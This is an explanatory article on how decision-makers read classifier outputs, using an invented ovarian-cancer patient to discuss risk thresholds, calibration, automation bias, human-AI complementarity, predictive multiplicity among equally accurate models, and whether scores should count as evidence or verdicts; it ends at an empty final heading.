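# How people use classifier outputs: abstention, multiple scores and decision support

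## What does a classifier's output tell the person who has to decide?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it may label a tumour malignant or benign, or predict whether a borrower will repay or default. Developers usually build one by machine learning, fitting a model to many past cases whose outcomes they already know. Hospitals, banks, courts and employers all use classifiers, often for what researchers call decision support, in which a doctor, loan officer or judge looks at the output and then decides. The person deciding rarely sees how the classifier works. She sees a word or a number on a screen, and much research examines how informative that output is and how people use it.

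### From a patient to a label

Anna, an invented patient, is 58 and has a mass on one ovary. Her gynaecologist must decide whether to refer her to a cancer surgeon or manage the mass more conservatively. The hospital has a classifier with six inputs: her age, the largest diameter of the mass, the proportion of it that is solid, her level of a protein called CA125, whether both ovaries have tumours, and whether the mass has small outgrowths with blood flow. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the same six in its models of ovarian cancer.

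The score leaves out much of what the gynaecologist knows about Anna. She can see how ill Anna looks and hear how the symptoms began, but such things are hard to code as inputs, as Rastogi, Liu and colleagues point out in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022). The six inputs the classifier does use may not all be measurements. In the Leuven hospital data that Barreñada and colleagues used, 31% of the CA125 values were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with estimates computed from the other five inputs. This is ordinary statistical practice, but a score based on an estimate looks the same as one based on a measurement unless the display marks the difference.

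The category a classifier predicts can also differ from the one the decision-maker cares about. Surgery will show whether Anna's tumour was malignant, but many outcomes leave no such record, so developers train the model on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Rastogi and colleagues describe a hospital tool for predicting which patients needed care. Its developers had used the cost of a patient's care as the proxy for need, and this contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones.

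The classifier uses the six inputs to compute a score, which is the number it gives to a category. Here it gives "malignant" a score of 0.70, which most people would read as a 70% probability. One woman may score 0.70 because of her age and a mostly solid mass, and another because of a very high CA125, but the score doesn't show which inputs accounted for it.

The threshold is the score at which the output changes. A common threshold in ovarian cancer diagnosis is 10%, so Anna's gynaecologist sees the label "high risk". She would see the same label for a woman at 11%, and "low risk" for a woman at 9%, although their risks are almost the same. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) object in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that a label treats everyone on one side of the threshold as if they had the same risk.

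Nor does the line come out of the data. Wynants and colleagues worked through an example with ADNEX, a published ovarian cancer model, by putting a harm on each outcome, roughly the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness. They set 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for a needless operation and 0 for a healthy woman left alone. If a woman's probability of cancer is p, operating has an expected harm of 15p + 5(1 − p), and not operating has an expected harm of 95p. The two are equal when 5(1 − p) = 80p, which gives p = 5/85, or about 6%. Above that, operating does less harm on average. Someone who weighs the harms differently will get a different threshold from the same model, and the accuracy figures move with it:

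| Threshold | Cancers labelled "high risk" (sensitivity) | Benign tumours labelled "low risk" (specificity) | "High risk" women who have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 76% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% |

The threshold in the 31% row produces the fewest mistakes in total. Minimizing total mistakes counts a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, so this threshold isn't a neutral choice. If Anna had scored 30%, that same score would make her "low risk" in this row and "high risk" in the three rows above it.

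DermaSensor's *Device Label* describes a handheld device for checking skin lesions. For a suspicious lesion, it displays "Investigate further" and a score. For the rest, it displays "Monitor" and no score. According to the maker's summary of its clinical evidence, 16.0% of all positive results were melanomas, compared with 47.4% of those that scored 8 to 10 and were scanned by dermatologists. DermaSensor does not separate the effect of the score from the effect of who did the scanning. Either way, "Investigate further" covers lesions with very different chances of being melanoma, and a doctor who reads only the label cannot tell them apart.

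Labels can still be useful. Wynants and colleagues accept that a risk group tied to a recommended action makes the decision easier in emergency medicine, where nobody has time to deliberate. They object to building the threshold into the model, because the person deciding then never sees the score and cannot apply a threshold that suits the case.

### What a score of 70% means

A score should be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of cases scored 70% turn out positive, about 10% of cases scored 10% do, and so on. A model can be calibrated without being able to rank cases, and it can rank cases well without being calibrated. For example, a classifier that gave every woman in the ADNEX data a score of 41%, the proportion who had cancer, would be calibrated but useless for telling which women had it.

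A model can also rank people well but misstate their risk, which is easier to miss. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. Researchers had checked both on two million patients. The models ranked people about equally well. Given one person who developed the disease and one who did not, each model gave the higher score to the one who developed it about 77% of the time. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2 would select.

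Calibration often doesn't carry over from one hospital to another, either. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that its developers built on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its scores were too high overall and too extreme, and the researchers had to refit it. A doctor who wants to know whether she can take her hospital's "70%" at face value will often find no published answer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) includes a calibration plot among the essential things to report. Yet according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, medical machine-learning studies still leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure.

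Suppose, though, that Anna's 70% is calibrated. Then about 70 of every 100 women with her score have cancer, but the gynaecologist can't tell from the score whether Anna is one of them. The women may also differ in risk. If 50 of them belong to a group in which 90% have cancer, and the other 50 to a group in which 50% do, there are 45 cancers in the first group and 25 in the second, or 70 in all. The score is then calibrated, even though 70% is the wrong risk for both groups. If the gynaecologist knows which group Anna is in, she has good reason to move away from 70%.

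Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. Anna belongs to indefinitely many groups (women aged 58, women with this CA125 level, women with this family history), each with its own rate of cancer, and the choice of inputs determines which rate the classifier outputs. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that a truly individual risk does not exist. They add that good calibration doesn't show how uncertain one patient's estimate is, because another model that is equally accurate across the population might give Anna a very different score.

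Barreñada and colleagues still hold that a model that improves outcomes across a population is worth using even if its estimates for individuals are unreliable, and that a gynaecologist with no other information should act on the 70%. They object to treating the number as a measurement of Anna.

### Relying too much, too little, and doing better together

Over-reliance means following a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Under both definitions, whether a decision counts as a mistake depends on how the case turned out. If the gynaecologist refers all 100 women who score 70%, she follows a wrong label 30 times, even though she was right to refer every one of them given the harms listed above. Counts of over-reliance in experiments therefore mix poor judgement with bad luck, unless the participants had some way to tell that the output was wrong.

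Automation bias is a narrower idea. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, uses a definition from Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong instruction, and an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omission errors get less attention, although a missing alert or a low score can actively reassure a clinician. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical decision support, treats this mechanism separately. The skin device's "Monitor" output can reassure in this way, but by the maker's figures, 3.4% of the lesions that get it are malignant.

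Wrong suggestions can lead trained people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The suggestions came from a simulated AI with errors planted in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the percentages do not carry over to any real product.

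The hope behind decision support is complementarity, where a person and a classifier together do better than either alone. The usual test is less strict and measures only whether people do better with the tool than without it. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians caught 66% of cancers unaided and 79% with AI. Specificity rose from 82% to 87%, although the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. These figures don't show whether the AI alone would have done even better.

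Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 results from 106 experiments, dating from 2020 to mid-2023, that all measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. They compared performance using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse on the stricter comparison with whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

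The result depended on the type of task. In decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options, the combination lost by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, it gained 0.19. That gain rests on only 34 results and is not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two types of task is significant. Classifiers are used in decision tasks, so they belong with the losses. So does Anna's gynaecologist, who makes the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a person did in more than 95% of the systems studied.

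Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same design on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. Results varied so widely between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to what would happen in any particular clinic.

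A later synthesis by the same team finds the same pattern with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for, read and code the studies, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but lost to the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, though the second figure comes from only 171 results. The agents included only studies of generative AI, not simple classifiers, so the 2024 figures are still more relevant to a case like Anna's.

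Those figures may underestimate human judgement, because most participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people one session with a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. In the 10 papers with outcome feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), compared with −0.17 without feedback. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Doctors do not always learn how their cases ended either, and where they don't, the 2024 average may be realistic.

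### A proposal for outputs that are harder to follow blindly

If a bare label discards so much and people tend to follow it anyway, designers might change what the screen shows. *Open, multiple, adjunct. Decision support at the time of relational AI* (Cabitza and Natali, 2022) lists properties that decision support ought to have, four of which directly concern the form of the output.

- **Multiple.** The system gives several complementary indications, such as each category with its score, or the answers of competing models even where they conflict. Anna's gynaecologist might see the output of a model tuned to miss few cancers beside that of a model tuned to raise few false alarms.
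- **Cautious.** The system withholds its answer when its confidence is below a threshold, which depends on the stakes and on the user's expertise or preferences.
- **Vague.** The system offers several plausible categories, chosen so that the list very probably contains the right one. ADNEX distinguishes benign tumours from four classes of malignant ones, so a vague output might name two of the five.
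- **Adjunct.** The system gives a second opinion, after the gynaecologist has already made and recorded her own decision.

The remaining items on the list are that a system should update on feedback from users (open), let them see how small changes to a case would change the output (continuous), show similar past cases (analogical) and ask users about their own confidence (reflective). Being cautious tends to mean showing users less, while being vague tends to mean showing them more. The paper applies caution to tasks with two categories, where the system should abstain when unsure, and vagueness to tasks with more than two, where it should always offer alternatives.

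The list reflects Cabitza and Natali's view that smooth, confident advice weakens people's skills and sense of responsibility. They want "programmed inefficiencies", deliberate obstacles that make people stop and think. They are making a design argument and did not run an experiment. Some of the evidence they cite has little to do with diagnosis, such as a finding that teams did better at virtual tasks when they worked with bots that occasionally made mistakes and admitted them.

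They also warn that friction may make people think harder but may also make a system seem less usable and so reduce its adoption. For example, a gynaecologist with a full waiting room can stop using the program.

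## Why do equally accurate classifiers disagree about the same person?

Cabitza and Natali suggest that a doctor might see the conflicting answers of several models. This assumes that good models conflict, and they often do. Suppose Anna's hospital rebuilt its classifier from the same patient records, and the new version was exactly as accurate as the old one. Anna's score might still fall from 70% to 40%, and the hospital couldn't tell from the accuracy figures which score to prefer.

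### The same recipe can produce different models

Developers normally test a classifier by training it on some of their past cases and counting its mistakes on the rest. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on this test. Small technical choices that have nothing to do with medicine then determine which of those models the developer gets.

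D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with an epidemic. In its early weeks, the case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate β minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. In an invented example, a β of 0.5 and a D of 5 give growth of 0.3 a day, and so do a β of 0.4 and a D of 10. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but they forecast different epidemics. In the two forecasts that they plotted, the peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

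One of their medical examples concerns acute kidney injury, a common complication in hospital patients. The researchers took a published neural network that predicts, every six hours, whether a patient will develop the injury within the next 48 hours. They trained 15 versions of it on the same records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and it determines the network's initial weights, among other things. The 15 models performed almost equally well, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the main measure.

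Next, the researchers altered the test records. Doctors diagnose the injury from creatinine, a substance in the blood that hospitals measure for most patients during a routine morning round. A sample taken at another hour often means that staff are watching the patient more closely. Kidney injury accompanied 6.2% of samples taken between midnight and 6 a.m., but 9.2% of those taken between 6 p.m. and midnight. The hour is therefore a useful clue, but it reflects the hospital's routine rather than the patient's kidney function, and other hospitals may have different routines.

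The researchers shifted the time stamps and deleted the blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in their random seed then changed their outputs for different patients. When early-morning records were moved to the late evening, one model dropped 1,700 alarms and the other dropped 1,663, but only 646 of these were the same. This shows that the two models relied on the hour in different ways, which the ordinary accuracy test had not revealed. The alteration was artificial, so the counts don't measure how many patients a real hospital would have missed.

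D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from the more familiar problem of misleading data. A model they trained without time stamps scored 36.8, as good as any of the others, which suggests that the data did not force every accurate model to rely on the hour. If it had, two identically trained models should share the same flaw. Removing the time stamps did not remove the clue entirely, because they could still recover the time of day from that model with 85% accuracy.

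### How to count the disagreements

The statistician Leo Breiman described a version of this problem in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). He called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman was concerned with explanations. If several models fit the data equally well but imply different accounts of how the data arose, a scientist has no good reason to believe any one of them. "Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) is about predictions instead, and uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models that perform almost equally well give the same person different predictions.

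Their definitions start from a reference model h₀, usually the most accurate one the developer can find, and a class of models H, such as all linear classifiers. R(h) is the share of the training cases that model h gets wrong. For an error margin ε, the Rashomon set is

S(ε) = { h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }.

If the reference model is wrong 10% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 11% of the time. Marx and colleagues then define two measures over the n cases in the data, where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

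ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set gives a different prediction from the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the reference model with one other model from the set. Ambiguity can count changes from different models for different people, whereas discrepancy counts only the changes from a single model. Discrepancy can therefore never be larger than ambiguity, and it can be much smaller.

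Marx and colleagues show the gap between discrepancy and ambiguity with 100 cases in four groups of 25. Four linear classifiers each get a different group wrong, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. But for each of the 100 cases, at least one classifier disagrees with the reference classifier, so the ambiguity is 100%.

Accuracy limits how often two classifiers can disagree. Suppose two classifiers sort the same 1,000 people into two categories, and each is right about 900 of them. They disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If they make the same 100 mistakes, they agree about everyone. If they share 50 mistakes, each has another 50 of its own, so they disagree about 100 people. If they share none, they disagree about 200. In general, if they share k mistakes, they disagree about 200 − 2k people.

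Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy, the largest share of cases on which a competing model can disagree with a baseline model, is at most 2R(h₀) + ε, where R(h₀) is the baseline's error rate and ε is the extra error allowed in the competitor. Less accurate models can therefore disagree more often. Real models usually disagree much less than this bound allows. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and were all about 75.9% accurate. On average, two of them gave different labels to 16.0% of the test images, although their accuracy would have allowed 48%. Classifiers built on a stronger network, with 86.2% accuracy, disagreed on 6.4%. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, disagreement rose to 50.9% for the weaker network and 25.3% for the stronger one.

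Marx and colleagues used records from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Their best linear classifier for predicting a new arrest was wrong about 32.7% of the people in the training data. A single classifier with an error rate within one percentage point of that could give a different prediction for 17% of people (the discrepancy), and 44% of people received a different prediction from at least one such classifier (the ambiguity). Across eight criminal justice datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

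These figures come from an exhaustive search. For each person, the researchers looked for the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction, and checked whether its error fell within the margin. When they instead trained 1,100 models conventionally, by varying the settings of a standard regression, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Anyone who compares a handful of models will therefore underestimate how many people could get a different prediction. The exhaustive search shows that a conflicting model exists, but not that a developer would be likely to build it. The 44% figure is the relevant one for a defendant who wants to contest a prediction, though 10% may be closer if a court wants to know what would have happened had its supplier made slightly different choices.

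### Where the differences come from

Developers' ordinary work produces a Rashomon set, usually without their intending it. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists routine steps that generate many models that perform almost equally well, including changing random seeds, trying different settings, restricting features, adding fairness constraints and using automated model search.

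A random seed affects several things at once, and Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three of them. They trained 100 neural networks varying only the initial weights, 100 varying only the order of the training cases, and 100 varying only dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On data in tables, the form a hospital record takes, varying the initial weights caused the most disagreement. It also made accuracy vary more, so fewer of those models fell in the Rashomon set, the group of models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best one's. Varying the order of the cases or the dropout generally gave a larger Rashomon set whose members agreed more. The number of near-equal models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. On images, the three sources differed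 much less.

**Training sample.** The patients in a dataset are a sample of those who could have been in it, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different model. Sampling also makes the accuracy estimate uncertain. For a classifier that is 90% accurate on 1,000 test cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point. A model that is one point worse on these patients could easily be better on the next 1,000. Marx and colleagues give this as the reason for having a margin, and they recommend basing its size on the uncertainty in the accuracy estimate.

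**Features.** Inputs often overlap so much that one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues studied genetic variants linked to pressure inside the eye, many of which nearly always occur together. They sorted the variants into 129 clusters and built 1,000 models, each using one variant from every cluster. The models predict eye pressure, but developers of classifiers also have to choose among overlapping inputs. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British people, the group they were trained on. On 14,898 people classed as "non-British" by their genes, performance varied far more, and a model's rank among British people barely predicted its rank in this group (a correlation of 0.135).

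**Preprocessing.** Developers clean and convert the data before training. For example, filling in the missing CA125 values in the Leuven data differently could have changed some women's scores. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) cites evidence that such choices strongly affect both the size of the Rashomon set and how differently its models behave.

Adjusting scores after training also affects whether models agree, because even a small shift moves people close to the threshold across it. Cavus applied three standard recalibration methods to models for nine credit datasets. Recalibration made badly calibrated models agree more, but it could worsen both calibration and agreement when models were already well calibrated, because the methods picked up chance patterns in the limited data available for the adjustment.

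**The choice of what to predict.** Developers can often choose among several outcomes as a proxy for what they want to measure, and models that predict different outcomes can disagree about the same person. The datasets that Marx and colleagues used, for example, record several outcomes, including any new arrest, an arrest for a violent crime and a failure to appear in court. If a court asked for a "risk score", a developer could defend predicting more than one of these. The models in a Rashomon set are compared by their errors on a single outcome, so the published figures for ambiguity leave out this source of disagreement.

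### Disagreement between probabilities

Two models can give everyone the same label and still give very different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows this with two classifiers for 400 artificial cases. The classifiers rank the cases almost equally well, are almost equally well calibrated, and make identical yes-or-no predictions. Yet one case scores 9.3% on one classifier and 40.0% on the other. If these were risk scores for ovarian cancer, only the second would be above the common 10% threshold for "high risk".

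Counting such conflicts requires choosing how large a difference matters, a cutoff that Watson-Daniels and colleagues call the deviation threshold, δ. Ambiguity then becomes the share of people whose score changes by at least δ under some model in the Rashomon set, and discrepancy becomes the largest share whose scores change that much under a single replacement model. They also define each person's viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest score under any model in the set. In the example above, the range would run at least from 9.3% to 40.0%.

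They applied the measures to logistic regression, a simple and widely used type of model. With a margin of 1% and a δ of 20 percentage points, they found:

| What the model predicts | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| New arrest (COMPAS data) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

In the apnoea row, replacing a clinic's model with any one of the alternatives would change at most 1.2% of its patients' scores by 20 points, which could reassure the clinic. But for almost every patient, at least one near-equal model would change their score by that much, which could worry patients.

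Some people are more likely than others to receive conflicting predictions. In the breast cancer data, under a slightly different margin, every case with a reference score between 45% and 55% was ambiguous. Unusual cases near the boundary between the categories were also prone to conflicting predictions, as were members of small groups whose data followed a different pattern from the majority's. For predictions of a new arrest, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. Marx and colleagues, who measured changed labels in predictions of arrest for violent crime, found a higher rate for African Americans (72.9%) than for white people (37.2%). An overall average can hide large differences between groups, and which group fares worst depends on the data and the measure.

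*Rashomon Capacity* (2022) proposes a measure that also works for more than two categories. The measure equals 1 for a person if every model in the set gives them the same scores, and it equals the number of categories if, for each category, some model assigns the person to it with certainty. For ADNEX, which has five categories, it would range from 1 to 5.

### What the error margin does to the figures

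Newer networks still have this problem. Apicella and colleagues trained networks to sort small colour photographs into ten categories, with an accuracy of about 86%. At least two near-equal models gave different labels for up to about half of the test images. For pictures of clothing, where accuracy was about 93%, the share was typically below 20%. This share is the same quantity as ambiguity, because if two models disagree, at least one must differ from the reference. But the study compared a pool of 100 trained networks rather than searching exhaustively, so the true ambiguity is probably higher.

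A wider margin can only add models to the set, so it never lowers ambiguity. Apicella and colleagues tried ten margins between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. For the colour photographs, ambiguity levelled off at moderate margins, and they conclude that a fairly small number of models already accounts for most of the disagreement. Ambiguity may also have levelled off partly because the pool had only 100 networks, so few were left to add once most had qualified. For the clothing pictures, nearly all the networks qualified even at small margins.

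Hsu and colleagues call an accuracy loss of 1% to 3% a typical margin, but some studies allow much more. Cavus keeps every model whose ranking ability is within 5% of the best model's. On one of the credit datasets, the best model ranked a random pair of opposite cases correctly 99.5% of the time, so a model that did so 94.5% of the time would still have qualified. It would get about ten times as many pairs in the wrong order, so the two are hardly equally good. The performance measure also matters. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that ambiguity and discrepancy changed considerably when they defined the set by ranking ability or calibration instead of by the quantity that training minimizes. A statement such as "44% of people are ambiguous" therefore means little without the margin, the performance measure and the class of models used.

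### High confidence does not rule out disagreement

Anna's 70% can be uncertain in two ways, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies. One possibility is that every good model gives her 70%, and the six inputs don't determine whether a mass like hers is malignant. In that case, more records of the same kind would not help, though a new test might. The other possibility is that good models give her anything from 40% to 90%. The data then have not settled what her score should be, and more records could narrow the range.

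The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. If no model can predict an outcome well, many different models will be about equally bad at it. Apicella and colleagues cite work by Semenova and colleagues showing that noisier data tend to enlarge the Rashomon set. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues increased the overlap between the two categories in their artificial data, ambiguity rose from 1% to 21%.

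A model's confidence need not show where other models disagree with it. In an invented example, classifiers A and B each examine the same 1,000 women, half of whom have cancer. Each labels 500 women "malignant" and 500 "benign", always with 95% confidence, so the confidence can't identify any women they label differently.

| Output of A | Output of B | Women | Women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
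| Malignant | Malignant | 480 | 465 (97%) |
| Malignant | Benign | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Benign | Malignant | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Benign | Benign | 480 | 15 (3%) |

Of the 500 women whom A labels "malignant", 475 (95%) have cancer. The same is true of B, and both are also right about 95% of the women they label "benign". The two classifiers are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated. Yet they give opposite answers, each with 95% confidence, for 40 women, half of whom have cancer. If Anna were one of the 40, her gynaecologist would need to see both scores to find that out.

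Real cases of this kind are probably less common than disagreements near the middle of the scale, where Watson-Daniels and colleagues found high ambiguity in all seven of their datasets. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) argue for also checking how a model's output responds to small changes in a case, because other models are more likely to share a confident prediction if it stays the same under such changes. They also warn that models can agree and all be wrong. In the example, A and B agree about 960 women and are both wrong about 30 of them.

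## Should the output count as evidence or as a verdict?

Suppose Anna's gynaecologist knows that an equally accurate model would have given Anna 40% instead of 70%. She can still treat the 70% as a verdict and follow her hospital's protocol for that number, or she can treat it as evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows. If she treats it as evidence, the classifier has partial authority, which means she can depart from its output, but only with a reason.

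### The argument for partial authority

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A score depends partly on modelling choices that have nothing to do with the person.
2. The person deciding often has relevant information that the model lacks.
3. The outcome a classifier predicts is often a stand-in for what matters in the decision.
4. Therefore the output should count as evidence about the case and should not settle it.

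Arbitrary modelling choices make a decision harder to justify. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) describes a "crisis in justifiability". If a lender rejects an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, the lender can't cite accuracy as the reason for using the model that rejected her. This doesn't show that a loan officer would judge her better, or even that her score is too low. Models can also disagree without affecting the decision. If good models give Anna scores from 40% to 90%, they all put her above the 10% threshold, so the gynaecologist should refer Anna whichever model she uses. For a woman whose scores run from 5% to 30%, the choice of model determines the label.

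Information that the classifier lacked gives the gynaecologist a reason to adjust the score up or down, and she can use probability theory to work out how far. A score of 70% means odds of 70 to 30. Suppose she notices a sign that, among women with Anna's score, is twice as common in those with benign tumours. The odds fall to 70 to 60, which is a probability of 54%. To bring Anna below the 10% threshold, the sign would have to be more than 21 times as common in women with benign tumours. So a score can be very hard to outweigh even when it is treated only as evidence. The gynaecologist must also avoid counting evidence twice. The classifier has already used the fact that the mass is mostly solid, so that fact gives her no further reason to worry.

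Black and colleagues distinguish the problem of using a stand-in from the problem of disagreement between models. If a hospital predicts patients' costs instead of their needs, every accurate model shares that flaw, so agreement among the models doesn't show that they predict needs well. But a person without the classifier may have no better information about what matters. A judge who wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime also relies largely on arrest records. The stand-in problem matters less in Anna's case, where the classifier predicts malignancy itself. But the decision also depends on whether she is fit for an operation and what she wants, which the classifier doesn't predict.

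Each of these premises is a reason not to treat a score as final, but none shows that a person should make the final decision. The hospital could instead average several models, add inputs or choose a better outcome to predict. The case for human discretion also depends on the claim that people who are free to depart from the score will do so mostly when it is wrong.

### The case for following the score

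That claim is doubtful. Human judgement is arbitrary too, often in ways that nobody records. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, imagine one hiring manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces and another who hires only people who enjoy puns. A patient's treatment can likewise depend on which doctor was on duty. If a score loses authority because another good model would have given a different one, the same should apply to a doctor's opinion when another good doctor would have disagreed. A classifier at least gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an auditor can check it for mistakes on thousands of cases.

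Statistical prediction also has a strong record against experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared the two across 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper.

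The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this debate in 1954, accepted that some facts should override a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But people may find such exceptions too often. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally harmful, overriding a yes-or-no classifier helps only when more than half of the reversals are correct. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 cases correctly, and a doctor reverses 10 of its labels. If 6 of the reversals are right, the total rises to 82, but if only 4 are right, it falls to 78. If she picks the 10 at random, only about 2 reversals will be right, because most of the labels were already correct, and the total falls to about 74.

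Overrides can also be biased. A manager who is allowed to override a score may do so more readily for applicants who resemble her. Creel and Hellman cite Albright (2019) on this risk. A system that only advises people can lead to larger disparities between groups than either the people or the system would produce alone.

These objections are strongest where the classifier is clearly better than the people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person in such cases made the results worse on average. The degree of partial authority should therefore vary, and a hospital could set it by recording every override and checking how many proved right. This is possible only where the outcome becomes known, whereas a bank, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

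### Averaging the models

If the complaint is that the score depends on which model the developer happened to build, a developer can build many and combine them. The simplest way is to average their scores. For two models, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use a known identity:

error of the average = (error of model 1 + error of model 2) / 2 − D / 4

Here error is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer), and D is the mean squared difference between the two models' scores.

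Anna's two scores are 0.70 and 0.40, which average 0.55. If she has cancer, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.225, while the squared error of the averaged score is 0.2025. If she doesn't, the corresponding figures are 0.325 and 0.3025. Either way, averaging the scores reduces the error by 0.0225, a quarter of the squared gap between them. Averaging therefore always does better than picking one of the two models at random would on average, but it doesn't always do better than the better model. If Anna has cancer, the score of 0.70 has a smaller error than the averaged score.

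Averaging also makes the result depend less on chance. Eaton and colleagues analyse stacking, in which a developer trains several models and then fits a formula that combines their scores. Suppose two developers each do this independently with k models, using data from the same population. The expected squared difference between their final scores is at most 4(Rₖ − R₂ₖ), where Rₖ is the expected error with k models and R₂ₖ is the expected error with twice as many. If going from 10 models to 20 would lower the error from 0.150 to 0.149, the bound is 0.004, so the two scores would typically differ by no more than about 6 percentage points. The advice is to keep doubling the number of models until the error stops falling.

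Agreement reached this way does not guarantee accuracy. Eaton and colleagues describe a case in which almost every model a developer could draw is useless and a very rare one is perfect. Adding models changes nothing until someone draws the perfect one, so the combined scores agree closely even though they are all bad.

### Reconciling the models

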